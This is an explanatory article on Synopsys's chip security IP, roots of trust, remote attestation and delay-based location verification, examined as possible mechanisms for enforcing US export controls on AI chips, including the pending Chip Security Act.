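# Synopsys hardware security IP and proposals for on-chip AI compute governance

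## What Synopsys licenses and what governance proposals ask of AI chips

Synopsys is an American company that sells chip-design software and licenses finished designs for parts of chips, known as semiconductor intellectual property (IP). Customers pay for the right to build these designs into their own chips, usually systems-on-chip (SoCs), which combine processors, memory, interfaces and other blocks on one piece of silicon or in one package. Synopsys's IP includes logic libraries, embedded memories, circuits that connect a chip to the outside world, and security IP, which holds a chip's secret keys, checks its software and encrypts its data.

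Security IP matters to AI governance because several proposals would have AI chips send signed reports to someone other than their owner. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, above all to China, but officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it leaves the exporter. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. To address this problem, CNAS argues for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built on a chip's hardware that help verify or enforce rules about its location or use.

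Location verification checks roughly where a sold chip is by timing its replies to servers at known locations. CNAS recommends using it to detect smuggling and to learn which countries and firms resell chips to China. Members of Congress have proposed it in the Chip Security Act.

Usage attestation is a signed report of how much or what kind of computing a chip has done. CNAS favours such reporting because an AI developer could show that it had followed a rule without giving an inspector its code or data.

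An operating licence is a renewable digital permission, and a chip stops or slows without it. In the version CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip uses up the licence as it computes. Operating licences are meant to make smuggled chips useless and to bring owners back regularly for security updates.

All three depend on security features that are not specific to AI. Whoever receives a location reply, a usage report or a licence request has to know which chip sent it and what software that chip was running. This requires a secret key that the owner cannot copy out, and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) that the owner cannot replace. The part of the chip that protects both is called the root of trust. It holds the chip's secret keys and checks the first software the chip runs, and all later security checks depend on it.

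Synopsys markets its roots of trust for a different purpose from the one in the governance proposals. *Securing AI at Its Core* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) makes the company's case for security IP in AI chips, and the threats it names are poisoned training data, stolen models and tampered decisions. The aim is to protect the people who build and use the AI system. In the governance proposals, the adversary may be the chip's owner, who is harder for the same root of trust to defend against because the owner has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to attack it.

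### From licensed block to data centre

AMD's MI455X accelerator shows how an AI chip gets from design to data centre. AMD designs it, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the compute dies on a 2-nanometre process and several of the other dies on a 3-nanometre one. The finished packages go into racks of 72, which AMD intends for data centres that train and run the largest models. Any licensed IP enters during the design stage.

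The IP vendor delivers a design and accompanying software. In *Securing Tomorrow's World*, a Synopsys white paper from October 2025, Malloy writes that customers who use the programmable version of the company's root of trust can develop their own firmware, starting from security libraries that Synopsys supplies as source code. The chip designer chooses the configuration, writes or adapts the firmware, and decides whose signature the chip will accept on firmware updates.

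The keys are added afterwards and also belong to the chip's makers. Synopsys says its root of trust lets chip manufacturers, and the equipment makers they supply, create an identity permanently bound to one device, which the manufacturer may then use on the owner's behalf for maintenance or to enable new features. Somebody must also certify that the key belongs to a genuine device, because an outsider can't tell this from the key alone. For one of its switch trays (network hardware, not a GPU), NVIDIA keeps the root certificate and uses it to certify an intermediate authority, which certifies each provisioning facility. The facility then certifies the individual device, so anyone who checks the device's signature is ultimately trusting NVIDIA.

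A data-centre operator therefore typically buys hardware whose identity the vendor issued and whose firmware the vendor signs. Operators want more control than this gives them. CHIPS Alliance (2026), from a consortium for open-source chip design, lists an October 2026 conference talk by engineers from Google and AMD on a common procedure for operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates, independent of the vendor's "birth" identity. Until now, each vendor's hardware has needed its own proprietary integration. A regulator could in principle enrol chips by the same procedure, though the engineers intended it for fleet management.

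Synopsys does not need to hold a key or sign firmware for a finished chip at any point in this sequence. A government that wanted chips to respond to location checks, or to stop working without a licence, would have to deal with the companies whose signatures the chips accept. An IP vendor could offer a supporting feature but could not turn it on in another company's product. However, a flaw in a licensed block can end up in every chip that contains the block.

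### The security product families

Synopsys names AI and high-performance computing (HPC), mobile, automotive, the internet of things (IoT), and aerospace and government as the markets for its security IP as a whole. The main families are these:

- tRoot hardware secure modules (HSMs) are self-contained roots of trust, either pre-built (the Vx line) or fully programmable (Fx), for IoT, industrial control, networking, automotive, media and mobile devices, to which Malloy adds AI and HPC data centres.
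- A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a key unique to each chip from tiny manufacturing differences, and Synopsys offers its version for IoT, consumer goods, data centres, cars, industry, defence, aerospace and healthcare.
- Secure key storage uses a PUF key to encrypt what a designer puts in a chip's one-time programmable memory, and Synopsys' *Secure Storage for Sensitive Data and Keys in Advanced Node SoCs* gives its markets as AI, HPC, IoT, automotive, and aerospace and defence.
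- The cryptography family, in which Synopsys includes cipher and hash engines, public-key accelerators and random number generators, serves the same broad markets as the portfolio at large.
- Interface encryption protects data on its way between a chip and its memory, its neighbours or the network, and Synopsys' *Protect High-Value Data Against Tampering and Physical Attacks* offers it for HPC, IoT, mobile and automotive SoCs.

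Customers can license these components separately. For secure storage, a customer first licenses the memory, then adds protection that either covers the memory alone or extends the PUF's keys to the whole chip. A chip may therefore combine Synopsys encryption on its memory interface with another party's root of trust. This means "uses Synopsys security IP" can mean very different things for governance. For example, an encrypted memory link does not identify a chip to a remote verifier.

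The Synopsys product closest to chip tracking is the PUF, which it acquired when it bought Intrinsic ID. In Synopsys's (2024) announcement of that deal, general manager Joachim Kunkel said designers were using PUFs for "the creation of a product ID for track and trace". In ordinary commercial use, track and trace means reading an item's identifier as it passes known points in a supply chain. The identifier shows which chip was read, but not where the chip went after the last reading.

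There is little evidence about which AI chips contain these blocks. Synopsys publishes an endorsement from a vice-president at an unnamed "Leading AI Chip Provider", who uses the security IP in chips for autonomous vehicles. Another comes from SiMa.ai, a start-up that makes AI chips for devices outside the data centre. Its head of silicon engineering included security in the IP the firm wanted from a single supplier. Synopsys names no data-centre accelerator among these customers' products. This is only weak evidence that such accelerators lack its security IP, because chip companies seldom advertise where they bought their security blocks. Still, the endorsements give no reason to assume that the chips targeted by export controls contain a Synopsys root of trust.

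### Three ways to obtain a root of trust

A company designing an AI chip can build its own root of trust, license one, or adopt an open-source design called Caliptra.

Nvidia builds its own security hardware. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs contain a dedicated security processor that starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the GPU has power and checks the next piece of firmware before letting it run. Software can also use this processor to read and change settings without new firmware, including confidential-computing mode and the configuration of NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Nvidia therefore already has protected hardware for controlling how a GPU behaves, and would have little need to license it.

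Building security hardware in-house takes specialists and time. The vice-president at the unnamed AI chip company told Synopsys that relying solely on internal development carried too much risk as attacks multiplied. As a testimonial, this is limited evidence, but the reasoning is sound for a smaller firm because a licensed block is already tested and often certified. Rambus, another Californian IP company, licenses a competing root of trust and announced a version for data-centre and AI chips in September 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs*.

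Caliptra is a root of trust whose circuit design and firmware anyone may inspect and build into a chip for free. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022 for processors, GPUs, storage drives and other data-centre devices. It began under the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, and the CHIPS Alliance now hosts its development. Anyone can contribute, but according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and decides who may use the Caliptra name.

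The founders argue for openness on the grounds that outsiders can check a security claim only if they can see the design. That argument is stronger for governance, where a government might have to trust a report from a chip that a foreign company designed, or a foreign buyer might want proof that a chip contains no hidden off switch. Size is not much of an obstacle. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 per cent of them for cryptography and key handling. At the usual four transistors to a gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or roughly 0.002 per cent of the 320 billion in an MI455X.

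Companies mix these routes. The basic Caliptra core can run beside a chip's existing root of trust, which sends Caliptra measurements of the software it has loaded. Caliptra then supplies the identity and the signed statement. Version 2.0, in 2025, added the parts a designer needs to build a full root of trust from Caliptra. The Rambus product works alongside an unmodified Caliptra core and handles traffic between that core and the rest of the chip.

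Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists a Caliptra block that gives each silicon package an identity and attestation, plus Google's own separate Titan chip as a further root of trust. AMD helped found Caliptra and advertises a silicon root of trust in the MI455X, but does not say whether that block is its own work, a licensed design or Caliptra. Amazon instead uses its own largely proprietary system, Nitro.

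SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written around the project's launch, predicted, based on conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every compute, networking and storage-controller chip they bought. In *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, ABI Research analyst Menting (2025) found that no vendor had announced a product line with Caliptra by December 2025, though she expected adoption to pick up in 2026. She sees a clear threat to companies that license proprietary blocks, and advises them to sell products that complement the open design. She lists Synopsys as a core member of the CHIPS Alliance, the organisation that develops the free alternative.

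### Who owns the processor inside tRoot

A root of trust contains its own small processor, and Synopsys no longer owns the one inside tRoot. Synopsys offers the programmable tRoot Fx with a choice of processors from the ARC SEM and ARC EM lines, and Synopsys (2017) announced an earlier programmable root of trust based on ARC SEM. GlobalFoundries, a chip foundry, acquired the ARC processor business on 1 June 2026, according to a notice since added to the 2017 announcement. Evertiq's *GF completes acquisition of Synopsys' ARC processor IP business* (2026) reports that GlobalFoundries has merged ARC with MIPS, a processor company it already owned, to serve cars, robots and embedded systems.

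Synopsys kept tRoot after the sale. When the two companies signed the agreement in January, Synopsys (2026) said it would keep and continue developing its security IP. In September 2026 its datasheet page still described tRoot Fx as built on ARC SEM processors, while MIPS's *ARC SEM Security Processor Family* now lists the same processors for sale under their new owner.

Synopsys did not disclose the terms of the sale, so it is unclear how long, and on what conditions, it may keep putting ARC cores in new versions of tRoot. The sale probably matters little for chips already designed, since both companies promised customers uninterrupted support. But a customer that writes its own tRoot firmware for a new chip now depends on Synopsys for the module and on GlobalFoundries for the processor and its MetaWare programming tools, which were included in the sale. Synopsys could move tRoot to a different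 processor. Caliptra and the Rambus product both use RISC-V, an open instruction set that many suppliers support, whereas ARC SEM has its own. Switching would require customers to recompile and retest their firmware, and Synopsys would probably have to take the module through security certification again.

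## How a root of trust identifies a chip and vouches for its software

Whichever processor tRoot contains, its first job is to stop a chip from starting with firmware from the wrong party, which it does by checking digital signatures. The firmware's maker uses a private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The module needs only a copy of the public key that nobody can alter, not the maker's private key. If the chip's owner could replace that public key, they could sign their own firmware and the chip would accept it.

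### From reset to a running processor

tRoot works beside a host processor, which runs most of the chip's software. Neustadter (2016), in *Secure IoT System Boot with a Hardware Root of Trust*, describes two ways for tRoot Vx to start a chip. In the stricter one, the host runs nothing until tRoot has approved its firmware:

1. At power-up, a simple hardware circuit copies tRoot's firmware from flash storage into the chip's main memory, or lets tRoot read it straight from flash.
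2. The circuit puts the host's firmware at a set place in memory where tRoot can reach it.
3. The circuit releases tRoot from reset, the halted state in which a processor waits before its first instruction. tRoot derives its internal keys from identity data held in the chip, tests itself and validates its own code.
4. tRoot checks the signature on the host's firmware. If the signature is valid, the host starts. If not, tRoot can hold the host in reset, or do whatever else the chip's designer has chosen.

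Alternatively, the host can start first from read-only memory, then use tRoot to check the later stages of its firmware. This suits devices that receive updates in the field, but the chip then also relies on the read-only code, which the chipmaker cannot correct after manufacture.

Because the designer decides what happens in step 4, one chip with tRoot might refuse to run unapproved firmware while another only records the failure. This matters for governance because an outsider cannot tell which a chip does just from knowing that it contains tRoot. A valid signature shows only who approved the firmware, so the chip will start approved firmware even if it has a flaw.

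tRoot's own firmware can sit in ordinary memory that the rest of the chip shares, which saves the cost of separate secure memory. A controller inside the module encrypts this code and detects changes to it, both at start-up and while it runs. The run-time protection that Neustadter describes covers tRoot's programs, whereas the signature check covers the host's firmware only at the moment of starting.

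### Keys, debug access and updates

After start-up, tRoot keeps the chip's keys away from the software that uses them. Its key management hardware derives working keys from a secret in the chip's permanent memory and loads them through dedicated ports into other security blocks, such as an encryption engine. Software can use the module to sign or decrypt data without having access to the key, through commands that Synopsys bases on PKCS #11, a common industry standard.

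Engineers use a debug port to halt a processor and read or change its memory, so an unprotected port would offer a way round these protections. tRoot therefore includes secure debug, which PSA Certified (2022), an evaluation scheme for the security of connected devices, defines as opening the port only to an authenticated party and making stored data unavailable, with any exceptions listed. A manufacturer can also switch debugging off before sale. Under version 2.0 of its specification (CHIPS Alliance, July 2025), Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, records the chip's debug state in a certificate that it generates at start-up. A remote checker can then refuse a chip whose debug functions are unlocked.

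Firmware updates need a version check as well as a signature check, because an old version still has a valid signature and an owner could reinstall it to bring back a flaw that the maker had since fixed. PSA Certified requires that a device install only versions newer than the one it has, which is called anti-rollback. In Caliptra, the version number is in fuses, which a manufacturer can set once and never reset. CHIPS Alliance also documents a fuse that turns the version check off, so the protection depends on how the manufacturer configured the chip. Synopsys sells encrypted storage, and its sponsored article in Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Trust At The Silicon Level* lists anti-rollback in AI accelerators among the uses.

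Caliptra can also require both the vendor and the owner to sign its own firmware. If the chip's fuses hold the owner's key, Caliptra will not start firmware that the owner has not signed. A vendor that wanted to add a governance function by updating this firmware would then need the owner's cooperation, at least for chips already sold.

A chip company could add a signed usage report to tRoot Fx itself, because Fx customers can write their own firmware. Synopsys supplies them with secure boot software, drivers and a cryptography library validated by the US standards agency NIST. tRoot Vx is a finished module with a defined security boundary and firmware components, offered to designers who lack the expertise to write security software. With Vx, the company would have to ask Synopsys for the feature or generate the report on the host and use Vx only to sign it. In the second case, the report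 would be only as trustworthy as the host's software.

### A key from manufacturing differences

Every chip also needs its own secret. Traditionally, the factory generates a key and stores it in the chip's fuses or other permanent memory. Someone in the supply chain therefore handles the key, and it remains in the chip when the power is off. Synopsys's PUF avoids both problems. Synopsys completed its purchase of Intrinsic ID, the PUF's developer, on 20 March 2024 for an undisclosed sum and planned a PUF research centre in Eindhoven, the Netherlands.

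The PUF uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory found in almost every processor. *SRAM PUF* (Bijnens and van der Leest, 2024) explains that each SRAM cell contains two matched halves that push against each other until the cell settles at 0 or 1. Manufacturing never makes the halves exactly equal, so most cells settle the same way every time the power comes on, and the pattern across thousands of cells is different in every chip.

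A few cells are so evenly balanced that they settle differently from one start to the next. Synopsys tested its PUF at temperatures from −55°C to 150°C, and under other conditions, and found that on average fewer than about 15 per cent of cells differed from the original reading. A cryptographic key with even one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct these errors.

The chip recovers the same secret at each start using "helper data", which it creates once, during enrolment. Suppose a toy version has five cells, which first read 10110. The chip picks a secret bit, say 1, and repeats it five times to get 11111. It compares the two strings position by position, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and stores the result, 01001, as helper data. At a later start, one cell flips and the reading is 10100. Comparing this with the helper data in the same way gives 11101. Most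 of these digits are 1, so the chip recovers the secret bit 1 despite the error.

Someone who reads the helper data learns only that the cells originally read either 10110 or its opposite, 01001. If each cell was equally likely to settle either way, both patterns are equally likely, so the secret bit remains unknown. The helper data can therefore be stored in ordinary memory, including outside the chip. It works only on the chip that created it, and any change to it prevents the chip from rebuilding the key.

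Real designs use stronger codes because the toy version would get each bit wrong almost 3 per cent of the time with 15 per cent of cells flipping. Bijnens and van der Leest put the average failure rate of Synopsys's method below one in a trillion. A second step, privacy amplification, condenses the slightly uneven pattern into a uniformly random key. The method needs about 1 kB of SRAM for a 256-bit key, or roughly 32 cells per bit. The chip rebuilds the key when needed and never stores it, so a chip without power contains no key to read.

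A basic identifier takes less memory. Synopsys' *Chiplet Security* gives a figure of 0.2 kB of SRAM for a "fuzzy" identifier, which is the raw, slightly noisy pattern. This is enough to recognise a chiplet (one of several small dies in a package), even one without permanent memory. But anyone who has read a pattern can copy it, so a remote checker needs more. Synopsys describes two stronger options: secret keys shared within the package, and a private key for each chiplet with a certificate from its manufacturer. A regulator checking chips remotely would need the second option, because it lets a chip prove that it holds its private key without revealing it.

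The PUF can also work inside someone else's root of trust. Synopsys says it can supply any of four secrets to Caliptra:

- The unique device secret (UDS) seed is the starting value from which Caliptra derives the chip's permanent identity key.
- The obfuscation key decrypts that seed inside the hardware each time the chip starts from cold.
- Field entropy is random data that an owner can add after delivery. Caliptra uses it to derive a second identity, which protects the owner if someone copied the original secret before the chip arrived.
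- The CSR HMAC key authenticates the chip's request for its first certificate, so that nobody in the factory can substitute a request of their own.

A company could therefore choose the free root of trust and still license the part that makes its keys from Synopsys.

### What the PUF's certificate covers

Synopsys advertises its PUF Premium as the first licensed design to be "PSA Certified Level 3 RoT Component". PSA Certified (2023) issued this certificate in September 2023 to Intrinsic ID, which Synopsys later acquired, for QuiddiKey 300. In a Level 3 evaluation, a laboratory with access to the design spends 35 working days looking for weaknesses and then trying to exploit them, including through physical attacks. A Level 2 evaluation takes 25 days and concentrates on software attacks.

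The certificate covers only a component of a chip. PSA Certified's *Intrinsic ID QuiddiKey 300* (2023), a promotional white paper, lists seven certified functions: two for identifying the product and the individual device, four for cryptography and keys, and resistance to physical attack. It does not list secure start-up or remote attestation, because a PUF supplies keys and other parts of the chip perform those functions. The white paper also says that a finished chip can "automatically inherit" the seven functions in its own certification. But under the scheme's rules, a function certified in a component does not automatically count as fulfilled in the whole chip. The laboratory that evaluates the chip still has to consider how the designer connected the parts.

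Level 3 is also meant for a fairly modest threat. PSA Certified's example of a high-value asset that needs this protection is a smart door lock. A smuggler with a data centre full of restricted AI chips could justify spending far more on an attack than a burglar could. The certificate is good evidence that independent testers examined the PUF, but weak evidence about how well it would resist an attack by a well-funded owner.

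### One remote attestation from start to finish

Suppose a regulator uses a server, the checker, to verify that a GPU in a distant data centre is genuine and runs approved firmware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general scheme for such checks, and Caliptra follows the same pattern.

The preparation begins in the factory. The chip derives a pair of keys from its unique secret and keeps the private one inside. The manufacturer certifies the public one. Later, whenever the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Caliptra also mixes the hash into the calculation of the key that the chip will use for signing. Altered firmware therefore ends up with a different key and cannot sign as the approved version.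 The check itself has four steps:

1. The checker sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce. Without it, the owner could record a reply while the chip was running approved firmware, install something else and send the old reply whenever the checker asked.
2. The chip signs the nonce together with the firmware hash. One signature has to cover both, or the owner could attach an old hash to a new nonce. Only the root of trust can use the private key, so other software on the chip cannot forge the reply.
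3. The checker verifies the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer. The chip's permanent identity key vouches for the signing key, directly or through further certificates, and the manufacturer's certificate vouches for the identity key. This step is necessary because anyone can create a pair of keys on a laptop and sign any hash with them. The checker should also make sure that the manufacturer has not revoked a certificate.
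4. The checker confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the hash with a list of approved firmware. A hash shows which firmware the chip started, and only the list shows whether that firmware is acceptable.

A trusted clock could replace the nonce, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many protected environments have no clock of their own. They also note that the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurement may be older. A server that started months ago may reply today with a hash taken at startup. If someone has since exploited a flaw to change the software in memory, the hash will not reflect the change.

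tRoot has the main ingredients for this procedure: a unique identity, protected keys and a verified start. Synopsys does not name remote attestation in its list of tRoot's main features, though Synopsys' *Deeply Embedded Security for Critical Applications* stresses that a device's integrity "can be measured and demonstrated". A chip company would still have to choose what the chip measures, set up the certificates and publish the list of approved hashes.

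### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that a genuine chip started with known firmware, if the chip's private key is still secret. An attacker who physically holds a chip is harder to defend against than a remote one, and Caliptra's designers left the most invasive physical attacks out of scope.

The reply does not show what the chip is computing. Two GPUs with the same firmware produce the same hash even if one is forecasting the weather and the other is training a language model. The chip could also hash its applications, as a further layer above the firmware. But a hash identifies a program, not the data it processes, and the regulator would have to add an entry to its list for every new version of every program.

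Attestation also does not show who owns the chip. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network. Every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer would pass attestation, so the company also needs a list of the individual machines it owns. Caliptra comes a little closer, because it can attest to the key the owner uses to sign firmware. But the key does not identify the company behind it, and a shell company could pass the key on with the chips.

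The check also doesn't show where the chip is, because the signed data contain a random number and a description of firmware, neither of which depends on location. A GPU that passed in Malaysia would pass again after a smuggler moved it to China.

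## How a chip could prove where it is

A server could check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before the reply arrives limits how far the chip can be from the server. Researchers call these machines landmark servers, and they have to be at known places and under trusted control.

### Timing a signed reply

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks a GPU that should be in a data centre nearby:

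1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate.
4. The landmark calculates the greatest distance the chip could be from it, and a central server compares the result with the chip's approved location.

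The calculation in step 4 is:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the signal's speed and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds (ms), the chip is at most 200 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

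A cautious regulator would use the full speed of light for v, because microwave links through air are almost that fast. The 2 ms reply then puts the chip within 300 km. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 ms, so the chip still cannot be there.

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables bend, routers queue messages and the chip needs time to sign. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit. Subtracting a typical signing time to tighten the limit would be risky. If the regulator subtracted 5 ms for a chip that signs in 1 ms, the chip could be 400 km beyond the calculated limit.

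An owner could also delay the reply on purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that this would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. A reply that takes 200 ms shows only that the chip is within 20,000 km, which is halfway round the Earth, so the chip could be anywhere. Since congestion can slow a reply too, the landmark should repeat the test and use the fastest result.

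The signature stops a computer in Singapore from answering for a chip in Shenzhen. The computer could forward the nonce to the real chip, but the answer would take at least 26 ms to come back. But if the smuggler had copied the chip's private key, the computer could sign the nonce itself and reply in 2 ms. The method therefore depends on the root of trust protecting the key. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 2,400 chips has to extract 2,400 keys, unless one flaw exposes them all.

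The server that hosts a GPU can relay messages between the landmark and the chip even if it is untrustworthy, because it can delay or drop them but cannot forge the chip's signature or make the signal travel faster. A chip designer could therefore use even a fixed-function module such as Synopsys's tRoot Vx to sign the nonce, and leave the networking to ordinary software.

### Where the landmarks have to be

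Landmarks need to be close to chips that are near a restricted country. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the chip's reply came within 1.4 ms. Several landmarks narrow down the location more than one does, because the chip must be inside all of their circles.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that delay-based methods can locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and IAPS found that an owner could fake them for about $200. Methods that use nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi routers are accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in good conditions, but they usually need an antenna on the chip and rely on insecure infrastructure. IAPS preferred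 delay-based methods because they are harder to fool and because enforcing export controls mostly requires knowing whether a chip is in a restricted country.

IAPS also warned that an owner could reply faster than the regulator expects by using dark fibre, which is spare cable leased for private use. This is a problem if the regulator estimates distance from ordinary internet delays. For example, if replies from Shenzhen usually took 40 ms, a regulator might pass any chip that answered within 35 ms, and a chip there could meet that limit over a private cable. The cable could not beat the limit in the formula, because that limit already assumes a straight cable with no congestion.

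### Borza's objections and the replies

Mike Borza, principal security technologist and scientist at Synopsys, is sceptical of tracking chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, he said that almost every method needs radio or network technology, and something inside the device that constantly works out its location while using little power. Somebody would also have to map fixed wireless equipment, including Wi-Fi hotspots and Bluetooth devices, and he called the Wi-Fi map that Google made years ago "quite obsolete". He expected huge costs, shorter battery life and a great deal of software, and thought people who wanted to keep using their devices could easily defeat the tracking.

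Borza was discussing devices in general, and his objections apply more to phones and wireless sensors than to data-centre GPUs. A GPU that answers timed messages needs no map of wireless equipment, because the landmarks' positions are already known. It has no battery, and an occasional signature uses trivial energy for a chip that draws hundreds of watts. It also needs no radio, because it can use its server's network connection.

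The cost of adding tracking also depends on the chip. In the same article, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon said a 2020 analysis found that embedding location tracking would make a $2 microcontroller cost $5, largely because of the secure rooms needed to program it. An extra $3 rules out the feature on a cheap microcontroller but is negligible on an AI accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

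Borza's point about software is partly right, because somebody has to write the firmware, run the landmarks and record where each chip should be. His warning that the location check could be defeated is the most serious. An owner who cannot fake a nearby reply can still disconnect the chip from the internet. The regulator then knows only that the chip is not replying. It could be in China, broken, switched off or in a data centre with no outside connection.

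Scott Best, who directs silicon security at Rambus, described a different attack in the article. If the chip measures its own distance from three Google servers, the owner of a private data centre can set up fake servers next to the chip to make it appear close to the real ones. Best proposes authenticating the network traffic and making the measurement part of the chip's start-up. This requires a security processor that can handle networking, which Rambus sells. Fake servers don't work when the landmark does the timing, because the regulator relies only on its own clocks.

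A chip needs to measure its own position mainly for geofencing, which restricts or disables it outside an approved area. Borza included geofencing among the ideas he thought costly and easy to defeat. His objection is stronger for geofencing than for verification, because a failed verification only alerts an official, while geofencing gives the owner an immediate reason to break the check. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface" but that geofencing could, because anyone who gained control of the shut-down function could disable chips. He considers verification more feasible in the near term.

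In the article, Mark Tehranipoor, of the University of Florida and the security firm Caspia Technologies, described a proposal that doesn't use landmarks, in which systems regularly ping their neighbours and detect if one of them leaves. Because this can show that the machines are still together but not where they are, it would catch the theft of a single server but miss a smuggler who moved a whole data centre's equipment at once.

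### What a landmark network would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later, much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers near the world's major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

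The estimates probably differ because they assume different coverage. At $25,000 per server per year, $1 million would run about 13 servers for three years, which might be enough for the main smuggling routes but not for the whole world. Renting servers could also lower the cost. Transformer describes a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, with landmarks running on Google's cloud. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer. But the server estimates leave out the cost of the inspectors who would have to follow up each suspicious result.

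*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found ping-based verification and physical inspections the most feasible. They found pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections, inspections by mail and other kinds of geolocation. Pings were also more cost-effective than physical inspections and scaled better as the number of chips grew.

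CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to investigate the leads it produces. One body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changed hands. That body could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, companies would choose their own methods so that industry could test them, and BIS could make one compulsory later.

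CSET expects this to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. IAPS was less cautious in 2024, when it called delay-based verification potentially "invaluable" to the authorities. CSET says "significant shortcomings" limit the method's effectiveness and net value and have received too little attention. A ping system needs inspectors because a chip can stop replying. The system can identify which data centre they should visit, but if a smuggler has already taken the chips away, the last good reply shows only where they used to be.

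### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for AI chips exported from the United States. It is not law as of 5 December 2026, but its supporters are trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster lead it in the House of Representatives, where the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, carried a report that a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*,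 2026).

Semafor reported in late August that the White House still opposed the Act and two related bills. But on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled that he supports a slate of bills to tighten controls on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Members of his committee want the bills in the year-end defence package.

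Negotiators are still settling the final wording, which Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected in December. The Act's requirements have already loosened. An August 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required every covered chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The version the committee approved in March 2026 required a way to detect illegal diversion, which need not involve locating the chip remotely.

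Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a further revision for the House defence bill on 28 June. It is a guide to the negotiations and may not match the final text. A seller could satisfy the requirement in any of these ways, subject to what the Commerce Department decides:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for, with extra conditions on how American companies control them
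- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- another method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips

Commerce would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days of the Act becoming law, propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year. Huizenga's text says the section does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. It does not ban Commerce from requiring them, and it preserves the department's powers under other laws. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

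Under this text, a chip designer would not have to buy a new root of trust. It could use keys and firmware already in its chips, or rely on audits and use no on-chip security. A foundry that only manufactures the chips would not have to add a mechanism. However, Commerce could demand information about the mechanism from "any person involved in the design" of an exported product. That might include a company such as Synopsys if a covered chip used the company's root of trust for location checks.

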